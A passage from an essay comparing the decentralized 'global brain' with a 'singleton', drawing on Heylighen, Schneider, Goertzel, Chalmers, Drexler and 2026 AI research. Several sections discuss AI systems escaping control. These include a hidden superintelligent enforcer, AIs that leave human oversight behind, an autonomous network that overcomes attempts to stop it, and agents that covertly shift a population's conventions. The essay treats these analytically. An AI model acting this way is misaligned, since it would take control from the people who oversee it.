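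List and Koenig-Archibugi found two existing views of a demos inadequate. On one view, a population is a demos if an outsider can attribute a coherent general will to it. But a population might seem to want one thing and still be too divided to carry it out. On the other view, a population is a demos if it has a close network of discussion, but people can talk constantly without arriving at a coherent position. Heylighen's global brain would have both shared values and such a network, so it would be well placed to become a group agent. It would still need procedures for turning discussion into decisions. These would not all have to be laws, since List and Koenig-Archibugi included informal institutions in a state's organizational structure.

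Even then, the world would be a singleton only if the resulting agent was supreme. A car company, for example, is an agent but not a supreme one, because a government can close its factories.

### Sorting the hard cases

The two questions help with arrangements that do not clearly fit either picture. In the table, "supreme" means that no other agent could successfully defy the agent at the top.

| Arrangement | Where most decisions are made | Is there a supreme agent? | Classification |
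|---|---|---|---|
| World market | Among buyers and sellers | No | A part of a global brain |
| World federation | In the member states | Yes, if members cannot defy it | Singleton, possibly with a global brain inside it |
| Free network with a hidden AI enforcer | Among the network's users | Yes, the AI | Singleton that looks like a global brain |
| Global brain with an AI as its central workspace | Among its parts, but the AI directs their attention | Only if nobody can bypass or replace the AI | Either |
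| Global network owned by one company | Among users, on the company's terms | Only if no government can restrain the company | Usually neither |

The world market has some claim to be an agent on the thin definition that List and Koenig-Archibugi used. Even a thermostat is an agent on that definition "with a little stretch", and Heylighen had compared the market to such a control system. However, economists can explain a rise in the price of bread by the choices of bakers and customers, without attributing a separate goal to the market. The market also lacks supremacy, because governments can tax it, regulate it or forbid a trade.

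A world federation could leave schools, policing and most taxes to its members and still be a singleton, as long as it could make them obey the rules it did set. If large members keep their own armies and can leave when they like, the federation is closer to a treaty among independent powers, and the world remains multipolar. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. Such a state could confine itself to a few worldwide rules, and it would then be hard to distinguish from the global brain with global institutions that Heylighen himself accepted.

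The idea of a hidden enforcer comes from Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent machine that would be virtually undetectable in everyday life. It would enforce only certain background conditions, such as basic security, and might encourage diversity if that served its goals. People would buy, sell, argue and edit encyclopedias as they would in a global brain with no controller. They could live their whole lives without noticing the difference, unless they tried to build a forbidden weapon and found they couldn't.

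This case shows why we shouldn't infer too much from how decentralized a society looks. On an ordinary day, a world where someone could intervene but doesn't need to may look the same as one where nobody could. In the assembler case, however, the enforcer would stop the laboratory, while the uncontrolled network might not.

### An AI at the center of a global brain

Ben Goertzel proposed something between the two pictures at the first Global Brain workshop in 2001. He drew on global workspace theory, which is about individual human brains. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized parts that usually work unconsciously and in parallel. When a problem is hard enough, the brain broadcasts it to all of them through a common workspace. The workspace holds only one problem at a time, which would explain why people think consciously about one thing after another.

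Goertzel suggested using an advanced AI as an engineered workspace for the whole planet. Heylighen doubted that a global brain would need one. He told Goertzel in H+ Magazine that billions of people and their computers could work on many difficult problems in parallel, so he saw no particular reason for a bottleneck to develop. Goertzel replied that a future global brain might take on problems far beyond any human's ability to solve, which could create a bottleneck. Heylighen agreed that this was worth investigating.

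If the AI only chose which problems to broadcast, it would resemble a very influential news editor, and the defiant laboratory could ignore it. But in H+ Magazine, Goertzel described a broader vision in which powerful AI systems would purposefully guide the intelligence of the world's computer networks. Such an AI would have a picture of the world's problems, priorities among them and a way to act on them, so it would meet List and Pettit's conditions by itself. Whether the world was then a singleton would depend on whether people could switch the AI off, replace it or work around it.

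Goertzel saw a drawback to this kind of coherence. Our surroundings already influence us in ways we do not notice, but he thought we would be less free, in some sense, if the influence came from a highly organized and reflective entity instead of a fairly chaotic environment, though we might feel just as free as before. Heylighen answered that culture is less chaotic than it seems, because it already supplies almost all our beliefs and habits. He expected a global brain to be easier to resist because it could explain its suggestions, and people could examine the reasons and reject them.

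Goertzel pointed out that Google does not explain its search rankings, because that would reveal its proprietary formulas. Heylighen conceded the point and called commercial secrecy a major obstacle to a true global brain. Users cannot easily tell whether a company has ranked something highly because it is useful or because somebody paid.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider centered a newer theory on commercial networks. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) called the older global brain literature mostly utopian and said its proponents had not anticipated social media bubbles or the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises.

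According to the hyperintelligence premise, AI will keep improving until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems. These include superintelligences, which would surpass people in every way, and "savant systems", which far surpass people in some ways but have serious deficits in others. Schneider considered this premise already true because the chatbots of 2024 could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also made up facts.

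The global brain premise is that at least one hyperintelligent system will have an extensive, integrated presence on the internet and will include or cooperate with leading apps and search engines. Her example is an "Alphabet Global Brain", which would grow out of Google's search, email, maps and other services as the company links them more closely. She put Google's share of searches at about 92 percent. She also noted how hard it is to opt out, for instance when an office edits all its documents in Google Docs.

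The nodes premise concerns people. A node is anything that supplies information to the system or does computing for it. A camera watching a beach only sends information, while a "dynamical node" also receives feedback and responds to it. Schneider thought brain implants might eventually connect people in this way, but that social media users are already dynamical nodes. They supply data about what holds their attention, and the platform's algorithms use it to choose what to show them next.

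The fourth premise is that if the other three are true, these people become part of a global brain, and the conclusion is that they do. The conclusion follows logically, but it depends mostly on the fourth premise, which counts any two-way connection as membership. A person could then become part of a global brain by scrolling through a feed for five minutes. They could be a member in this sense even if they had almost no influence on the system and the system had no goals.

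Schneider, who finished the article in January 2025, thought it was hard to determine whether any existing network met the global brain premise, because a network could have hidden capacities. Governments, for example, might secretly combine commercial data with their own sensors and supercomputers. She expected the premise to become true within five to ten years if it was not true already.

Her working definition of a global brain has five parts. It is a complex adaptive system, meaning roughly that its parts learn and adjust to one another and that much of its behavior arises from their interactions. It draws on a large amount of internet content, has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory and prediction, and includes nodes such as data centers, sensors and people. Finally, it is either "leashed in", meaning that an organization controls it, or "autonomous", meaning that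 it sets goals and pursues them by itself, perhaps in ways its owners can neither predict nor understand.

Heylighen's definition of a global brain rules out a controller, so a system under someone's control would not qualify. It usually wouldn't be a singleton either. Alphabet, for example, is a group agent, but governments can tax it, fine it or break it up. It would become a singleton only if it grew too powerful for any government to do these things.

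An autonomous global brain would have no outside controller, but it might be an agent. Schneider used "agential" in a sense common in AI safety and cybersecurity, which does not require beliefs, desires or intentions as philosophers understand them, so her autonomous global brain does not automatically meet List and Pettit's conditions. It probably would meet them if nobody could explain its behavior without treating it as having goals. It would be a singleton if it could also overcome any attempt to stop it, including attempts by other networks of the same kind.

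Schneider was also less confident than Heylighen that the parts would remain free. She described "dissolvence", in which parts lose some of their possible behaviors as they combine into a new whole. Cells in a body, for instance, can no longer do some things they could do as separate organisms, and the body is more efficient as a result. Heylighen expected people to gain choices as the global system developed. Both could be right, since a person may have thousands more films and jobs to choose from and still find it harder to live without the network.

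Schneider's main worry was that no one would be able to control such a system. Companies try to make their own AI products safe, but products from different companies interact, and she called these groups of interacting services "megasystems". Competing organizations build the parts, their safety measures may not work together, and no company or government has authority over the whole. She called this the megasystem control problem, and compared testing one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to explain how a flock behaves.

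As evidence that interacting AIs can behave unexpectedly, she cited OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which two teams of AIs stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over each other. The experiment shows that competition can produce strategies no one programmed, but the AIs were players in one small, closed game. It does not support the claim she needed, which is that rival companies' services would join into a single system with goals of its own.

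She also described a "network identification problem". One app can belong to several networks that use its data differently, and some participants may be secret, so even experts may not know where a network begins and ends, and people might not know how many global brains they belong to. This makes it harder to tell whether a singleton exists, because two networks that appear to compete might share enough parts to act as one, and a network that appears unified might contain opposing factions.

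### Why a global brain is more than a multipolar world

A global brain with no ruler would be more than a multipolar world with better communications. Whether a world is multipolar depends on who holds the most power, while a global brain depends on how its parts respond to one another, and good communications do not guarantee useful responses. Suppose two rival powers start with 100 missiles each, and each always wants 10 percent more than the other had the year before. Both will have 110 after one year, 121 after two and about 259 after ten. Even if they have perfect information and react without delay, every reaction makes the problem worse. A global brain would need reactions that reduce the problem, as bakers reduce a shortage of bread by baking more.

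A divided world might not have a single global brain. Heylighen considered whether countries might form separate federations, each with its own rules and few exchanges with the others, as happened to some degree in the Cold War. He wrote that this could produce competing superorganisms, though he thought it unlikely. Schneider's theory allows for several global brains even without such a division, because companies and governments may each run a network with planetary reach. If several of these were autonomous and none could subdue the rest, the world would be multipolar, with global brains as the top powers.

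A single global brain could also exist in a multipolar world. States might keep their armies and sovereignty while scientists, traders and programmers solved shared problems across borders. Such a world would be good at solving problems that people want solved, but much worse when a powerful state opposes solving them.

The world could stop being multipolar without becoming a singleton in the strict sense. Heylighen expected global integration to make organizations increasingly dependent on one another, making it harder for any of them to dominate the others. If that went far enough, no state or company could carry out a large project alone. The world would then have neither a ruler nor any independent powers, and the defiant laboratory would fail for lack of parts, electricity or staff. This would last only while the dependence was complete. A laboratory that learned to make everything it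 needed, which is roughly the purpose of an assembler, would become an independent power again.

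## Whether superhuman intelligence arises in one system or in a network

Superhuman intelligence could make a laboratory independent, much as an assembler could. If one AI system became far more capable than every rival, the system or its owner might overrule everyone else and found a singleton. If superhuman intelligence came from millions of people and machines working together, no participant would have such a lead, because each would depend on the rest for most of what it could do.

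Heylighen argued for the network in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) had examined the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

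In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers broke the argument into three steps for his critics. The steps are that human-level AI will exist within centuries, that AI above the human level will follow within decades, and that AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice will follow within further decades. All three assume that nothing like a catastrophe or a decision to stop intervenes.

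### The brain in a vat

Heylighen's title refers to a thought experiment in which a brain survives in a jar, without a body. He thought Chalmers's self-improving AI would be in a similar position and made four claims against it.

Heylighen began with the claim that intelligence needs rich interaction with the world. The claim comes from the study of situated and embodied cognition, which holds that thinking grows out of sensing and acting. A system with more senses and more ways to act can test more of its ideas. Heylighen had told Goertzel in H+ Magazine that the only practical way he saw to get the most interaction was to use everyone with a smartphone, plus sensors built into the surroundings, which together would interact with the world more than any laboratory computer could.

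Chalmers answered that engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. This would take more computing power but leave his argument intact. His answer addresses the idea that AI must remain cut off from the world, but it is less convincing about quantity, since one robot has far fewer experiences than eight billion people.

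Heylighen also argued that nobody can write an AI's values in by hand. A system that redesigns itself has to tell an improvement from other changes. A better translation program, for example, needs accuracy, but also tact, the right tone and a sense of when a joke will offend. Nobody could list everything that "better" covers. Chalmers found it intriguing that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it leveled off. But he noted that the only reason Heylighen gave for such a lack was that values need a rich environment, so the problem would disappear for an AI that had one.

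To examine the claim about diminishing returns, suppose that a system's first redesign raises its ability by 10 points and that each later redesign adds *r* times as many points as the one before. After *n* redesigns, the total gain is 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or 10*n* if *r* is 1.

| r | Gain after 10 redesigns | Gain after 50 redesigns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Stops at 20 |
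| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | Stops at 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | Steady growth |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | Explosion |

Heylighen in effect claims that *r* is below 1 for a closed system. Chalmers assumed that it is at least 1, so that a gain in a designer's intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the intelligence of what it designs. He thought his whole argument might depend on this assumption, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. Neither man had any measurements of *r*, and as the table shows, values of 0.9 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart at first.

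Chalmers also argued that even if machines could not become much cleverer than people, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses at the Manhattan Project did in five years, and he thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

Heylighen's last claim was that a network benefits from every advance that benefits a single system. If someone invents a better learning algorithm, other people can add it to the network, which then has the algorithm as well as all its people, sensors and records. On this reasoning, a lone AI could never get ahead of the network. This holds only if the invention reaches the network and being connected to billions of slower parts doesn't hold the network back.

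### Goertzel's AIs that leave

Goertzel agreed with Heylighen that a global brain was emerging, but doubted that it could keep up with individual AI systems. He expected someone to build human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few decades, possibly sooner. AGI usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Goertzel expected it to run on a fairly small group of computers and use the internet as a background resource. At first it would join the global brain and make it much more intelligent. Later, he predicted, some of these AIs would leave both the global brain and human affairs behind, after using them to learn and improve themselves.

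Goertzel's reason was that people can absorb only so much change in a year, so AIs that stayed closely involved with them would have to advance at a pace people could follow. AIs that left would have no such limit and would develop in directions people could not understand. He saw no clear reason why this should destroy humanity, though he knew others feared it would.

Heylighen replied that the data people had put online mattered more than the AI. Without those trillions of pieces of data, he said, such a system couldn't solve many real-life problems, so it would do best to remain rooted in the global brain. He suspected that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, for example, would be of little practical use without its huge store of human-made text. Goertzel answered that Watson only looked things up, whereas a true AGI would use what it read in its own thinking and might arrive at ideas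 unlike anything on the web.

Goertzel and Heylighen were partly talking about different kinds of dependence. If an AI needs the global brain only for knowledge it can learn and keep, it could later leave, as Goertzel suggests. Heylighen is right if the AI needs a constant supply of new information, as a trader needs current prices.

Heylighen also thought it irrelevant whether an AGI ran on a few machines or across the whole internet, just as nobody cares where Google keeps its computers. The difference may not matter to someone who wants an answer to a question, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a singleton is forming, because the owner of the machines can decide who uses the AI and for what.

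### Theorems from a machine

In 2012, Heylighen saw little progress in stand-alone AI and expected little. By 2026, AI had gone far beyond his expectations. On November 20 of that year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

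Progress has been quick on more ordinary work too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. About half the time, the models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

These results come from tasks whose answers can be checked, where rich interaction with the world matters least. A model can try a million steps of a proof, and a program can check each one. To test a new drug, however, researchers have to give it to patients and wait. Heylighen's claim about interaction therefore remains plausible for medicine, politics and most of daily life, but it is false of intelligence in general.

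He was right about where the knowledge would come from. Large language models learn first from an enormous body of text that people wrote for one another, including several centuries of mathematics, so the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis was not a brain in a vat. But Goertzel was right about what a machine could do with such knowledge, since the text did not already contain the proof.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the usual methods for training AI models on human values. Developers collect people's preferences between a model's answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the first to score well with the second. Some developers also write a list of principles and have an AI judge answers against it. Human judgment does have to come from outside the model, as Heylighen thought, but after training it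 stays in one company's model, even if that model isn't connected to a planetary network.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, defends a view close to Heylighen's. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things that no individual can. He gave the example of *kaizen*, a Japanese system of factory management. Workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process became better at improving their own step.

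Weyl said that separating AI from people makes it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable, and useless, because it has no part in production. It is hard to call a machine that proves theorems useless, but the warning about danger may still be sound. If a corporation is already a superintelligence, then a corporation with a powerful AI is a stronger one, which revives the worry that a single organization could get ahead.

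### Ten thousand agents under one company

Another of the year's results seems to favor the network. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). One agent would have to run day and night for about a century to work as many hours.

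This was collective intelligence of a sort. If each agent took the part of the problem it could handle and left the rest to others, the work would have resembled the passing of challenges that Heylighen described. It also supports Chalmers's fallback, since the agents' numbers and speed did much of what greater cleverness might have done.

But it was not a global brain by Heylighen's definition, which rules out control by any organization. OpenAI chose the problem, started the agents and could have stopped them at any time. Heylighen's argument for diversity also counts against a collective made up of copies of one model. Suppose each of five people has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a mistake. If they work independently, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If five copies of one model share the same blind spot, they will all miss it 1 time in 10, and adding another 9,995 copies won't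 help.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of a model also have advantages, since they can exchange information very quickly, are less likely to work at cross-purposes, and can all deal directly with one coordinator, without layers of management. Their sameness makes it easy for them to act as one, and also hard for them to catch one another's mistakes. That weakness matters less in mathematics, because a proof checker doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it could be serious in a field without such a checker.

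Under List and Pettit's conditions, a company and its agents would together be a very capable group agent. Ten thousand agents with one owner can therefore give that owner a lead, just as a single giant machine could. Heylighen's argument is about how many parts an intelligence has and how they connect, but the danger of a singleton depends on how many independent parties control those parts.

The agents may have had help from a wider network. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the idea reached the company through talk among mathematicians, and such talk is much closer to what Heylighen had in mind than the agents were.

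### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent receives the request, asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyzes the trend, and then combines the results.

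The argument is mostly economic. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates a market for specialized agents. Common communication standards let these agents find and hire one another. As connecting them gets cheaper, the network gets denser, and it might eventually be able to do nearly everything people can. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. It might emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks, and it might go unnoticed at first. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

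The network could include people as well. A group of agents might hire a person to inspect a building or give an expert opinion, while the group set the goals and did all the coordinating. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Heylighen's global brain also combines people and machines, but he expected it to help people with their own problems, whereas this arrangement would use them as contractors.

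One premise of the hypothesis is that a single model must always leave large gaps for others to fill. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours, and that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities. The 27-hour tasks that models managed in late 2026 weaken this premise. The argument from cost still holds, because even if one model can do everything, using it for simple tasks such as sorting invoices may be wasteful.

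The hypothesis also leaves open whether a patchwork would be closer to a global brain or to a singleton. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both a market in which agents buy one another's skills and a tightly organized group like an automated firm, and they think either might arise with or without a central coordinator. A patchwork without a coordinator would look much like the network that Heylighen described, or the one that Schneider expects to grow out of linked apps and AI systems. But if there were a coordinator, whoever ran it could gain the lead that the network was supposed to prevent.

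### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought that picturing advanced AI as a mind had misled people, and he instead pictured it as a growing set of services, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. Together, these services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any single agent having to do it all.

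Drexler accepted that AI would speed up its own development. He reasoned that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. But he thought the improvement would happen across the whole system of research and development, with stable programs building other stable programs. A translation service, for example, doesn't have to rewrite itself. He expected an agent that did rewrite itself to arrive late, because it would be harder to build. By then, he thought, the world would already have superintelligent services, including security services that could restrain the agent, so a lone superintelligence would have no lead to exploit.

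He conceded that a developer that gathers information from many copies of a product can have "decisive advantages", and gave the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that learns from millions of miles of driving a day. Intelligence may well need millions of devices sensing and acting in the world, as Heylighen's claim about interaction suggests, but one company can own what those devices learn, so the need for interaction can favor a single developer.

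### What the mathematics of specialization assumes

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, tried to prove that a team of specialists beats a single general model. They start with the "Average Trap". Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, which works best at 0 for poetry and at 10 for tax returns, and both tasks are equally common and equally sensitive to errors. A single model will settle at 5 and be mediocre at both tasks, while two specialists can each use the right setting.

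The larger effect concerns data. Let *D* be the number of independent features a general model has to learn about, *d* the largest number any specialist has to learn about, *K* the number of specialists, and *ε* the error we are willing to accept. Leaving out constants, Liao and colleagues find that

data for specialists / data for one model = Kᵈ × ε^(D − d).

With five specialists, *D* = 20, *d* = 4 and an error of one half, the ratio is 625/65,536, so the specialists need about a hundredth of the data. Their advantage grows rapidly as the acceptable error shrinks.

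This best case assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Liao and colleagues therefore add an overlap *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks that share everything, and multiply the exponent *D* − *d* by 1 − *γ*. They conclude that specialists keep an advantage at any overlap below 1, but this holds only if the acceptable error is small enough. With the same numbers as before, the advantage disappears at a much lower overlap.

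| Overlap between tasks (γ) | Data that specialists need, as a multiple of what one model needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 39 |

Real tasks overlap a good deal. Someone who learns to write clear English gets better at contracts, emails and scientific papers all at once.

The derivation also assumes plenty of data and a router that nearly always sends a task to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues do consider a router that makes mistakes. If it is a neural network, its error rate grows with the square root of the number of agents, so going from 100 to 10,000 agents makes errors ten times as common unless the router gets more training data. Adding agents increases the benefits of specialization, but too many agents interfere with one another. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that teams of AI agents often fail in practice, which they blame on poor design.

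The formula's most doubtful assumption is that a single model must learn all 20 features at once, without distinguishing between the tasks. A large model can learn to tell writing a poem from preparing a tax return. Some models contain specialized subnetworks and a router that chooses among them. Liao and colleagues agree that this design, called mixture of experts, rests on the same principle as their own. The mathematics gives a reason to specialize, but the specialists could be parts of one model, agents in one company or firms all over the world.

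### Research inside a few laboratories

The best evidence for concentration comes from the companies that build AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, without AI the company would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace.

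This is the loop that Good described, though people are still part of it. It is also the automation of research that Drexler expected, but much of it is happening inside one company. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

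So far, the findings count against Heylighen's claim about diminishing returns. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that there are no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself, though the estimates might be wrong or bottlenecks might still appear. However, the record covers only one year of faster progress. Heylighen could also say that nobody has yet tested his claim, because it concerns closed systems, and a laboratory hires people, buys computers and learns from its customers.

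His claim that the network shares in every advance is harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. So the world gets the products and the theorems, but not necessarily the methods that produced them. Heylighen had made a similar complaint in H+ Magazine, where he strongly suspected that the recommendation formulas of sites such as YouTube could be much more efficient but couldn't show it because the formulas were secret.

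Faster research also widens the gap in ability that a short lead creates. Suppose one company is always six months ahead of the next. If both companies double their pace, they make as much progress in those six months as they used to make in a year. At ten times the pace, they make five years' worth. The gap in ability may then be large enough to matter in a conflict, even though the lead is still six months.

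So far, no company has been alone at the forefront of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. These releases suggest a multipolar arrangement of a few powerful rivals with similar capabilities, rather than a singleton or a global brain.

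Turning a narrow lead into a singleton would be difficult, as one of Goertzel's own proposals shows. In his reply to Chalmers, he suggested building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat above the human level that would detect and prevent attempts to build more such systems until people understood the risks better. If nobody could defy it, it would be a singleton, at least over AI research. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he argued that an AI that can police the world is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so by the time the nanny was ready, someone would probably have a more capable ordinary AI. He wrote that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but that a single breakaway group could still get there first.

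## Conflicting goals in a self-organizing system

Rivals of similar strength, such as the leading AI companies, could still get along if they wanted compatible things. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen gave several reasons to expect that the goals of people, companies and countries would become more compatible. They would lose a lot by leaving a connected world, global communication favors common standards, and people everywhere share most of their basic values. The parts of society also keep adapting to one another, which should make them obstruct each other less.

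### Four reasons to expect less conflict

A country that drops out of the global system loses trade, new technology and the help of others. Heylighen thought that a large bloc of countries leaving together would do little better. Each advance makes further advances easier, so a small difference in the rate of progress between two blocs grows into a wide gap. If two equally rich blocs grow by 3 percent and 2 percent a year, the first will be 63 percent richer than the second after 50 years. The slower bloc comes under pressure to open up, as he thought the Cold War had shown.

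This is a good argument against leaving, but many conflicts are between parties who stay. A country can trade with everyone, import their technology and still claim its neighbor's fishing grounds. A bloc that falls behind also has a reason to copy whatever made the other bloc rich, but that may not include the other bloc's goals.

The argument about standards is that people choosing between equally good options tend to pick the one they meet most often. Fast global communication should therefore lead everyone to the same choice, as buyers of video recorders once settled on VHS over Betamax. The political scientist David Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replied in 2025 that global communication was not having this homogenizing effect, "quite the contrary". He gave no figures, and the two claims are partly about different things. Many more people care about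 religion and borders than about the shape of a video cassette. A network that helps them find others who agree with them can strengthen a minority view as easily as eliminate it.

Heylighen pointed out that all ethical systems condemn murder, theft and lying. He and a colleague, Jan Bernheim, had also looked for the social conditions that go with happiness in different countries, and he found their list remarkably similar to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Ronfeldt thought that disputes over which values are universal, and who gets to assert them, had grown since then, particularly as China became more powerful.

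Even people who agreed completely on the list could still rank its items differently. Suppose three equally large blocs all value safety, freedom and wealth, and have to agree on rules for a risky new technology.

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety | Freedom | Wealth |
| B | Freedom | Wealth | Safety |
| C | Wealth | Safety | Freedom |

If two blocs out of three put safety above freedom, two put freedom above wealth, and two put wealth above safety, then whichever value came first, a majority would prefer another, even though all three blocs agree about what is good. Heylighen accepted that how to apply shared values in practice mostly remains open to discussion, and he expected the global network to speed that discussion up. But discussion will not resolve this conflict unless at least one bloc changes its ranking.

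Heylighen's argument from mutual adaptation starts with the division of labor. One firm's output is another firm's input, so a supplier whose goods do not suit its customers has to change or go out of business. As each part adjusts to the parts around it, the whole becomes more efficient and coherent without a plan. In the transcript of their 2021 conversation, the biologist Wilson asks Heylighen how agents that each follow their own strategy could add up to a system that works well as a whole. Heylighen answers that the whole consists of agents adapting to one another, and he gives termites and Wikipedia as examples.

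Termites all build the same mound, but when two parties want the same scarce thing, each adapts to the other by trying to outdo it. Heylighen had described this case himself in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), written with the American psychologist Donald Campbell, which used the example of trees in a forest. If one tree grows taller, it takes light from its neighbors, so they have to grow taller too. They all end up with about as much light as before, but their trunks take more energy to maintain and are more vulnerable to storms.

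In a lichen, by contrast, an alga makes organic matter from the air, and a fungus turns that matter into things the alga needs but cannot make. An improvement in either partner helps both. Mutual adaptation leads to cooperation when the parties need each other's products, and to an arms race when they need the same limited resource. Heylighen and Campbell thought similar competitors were the most likely to end up in a race that leaves them all worse off.

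### Conflicts that settle themselves

Self-organization deals best with conflicts in which everyone would rather agree than get their own way. Suppose a new country has no rule about which side of the road to use, and 60 percent of drivers keep to the right. A driver who keeps to the right will match 60 percent of oncoming cars, compared with 40 percent for a driver who keeps to the left. Keeping to the right is therefore safer, and its advantage grows with each driver who switches.

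Imitation does the rest. Suppose that in each round drivers copy a practice in proportion to how common it is and how often it works. If *x* is the share who keep to the right, the share in the next round is

x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

Starting from 60 percent, the share rises to 69, 84, 96 and then 99.8 percent. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because a driver who breaks it is the first to suffer.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that AI agents can reach conventions in much the same way. They created populations of 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each had to name a letter from a list of ten, and both won 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. With three of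 the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. Populations of 200 took about as many rounds.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier games chose each about half the time, but the populations favored M. For one model, Llama 3.1, Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents reacted to failure. After two mismatches in a row, agents chose M 85 percent of the time if their last partner had said M, but chose Q only 45 percent of the time if their last partner had said Q. Testing such agents individually, before they had any experience, would not have revealed this bias.

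Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent, or 2 percent of the population, was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it could take as many as 67 percent. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

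These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But the wide range of thresholds makes it hard to predict how secure a leaderless agreement among AI agents would be. If the threshold is low, a company or government could change a convention by running a few agents that always stick to a different one, and the other agents might adopt it without detecting the outside influence.

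The driving game also shows why a global majority does not always win. The calculation assumes that any driver may meet any other, but British drivers mostly meet British drivers. If 95 percent of the cars a driver meets are local and keep left, it doesn't matter to that driver that most of the world keeps right. Common standards should therefore spread fastest where people deal directly with strangers abroad, as on the internet, and slowest where they mostly deal with their neighbors.

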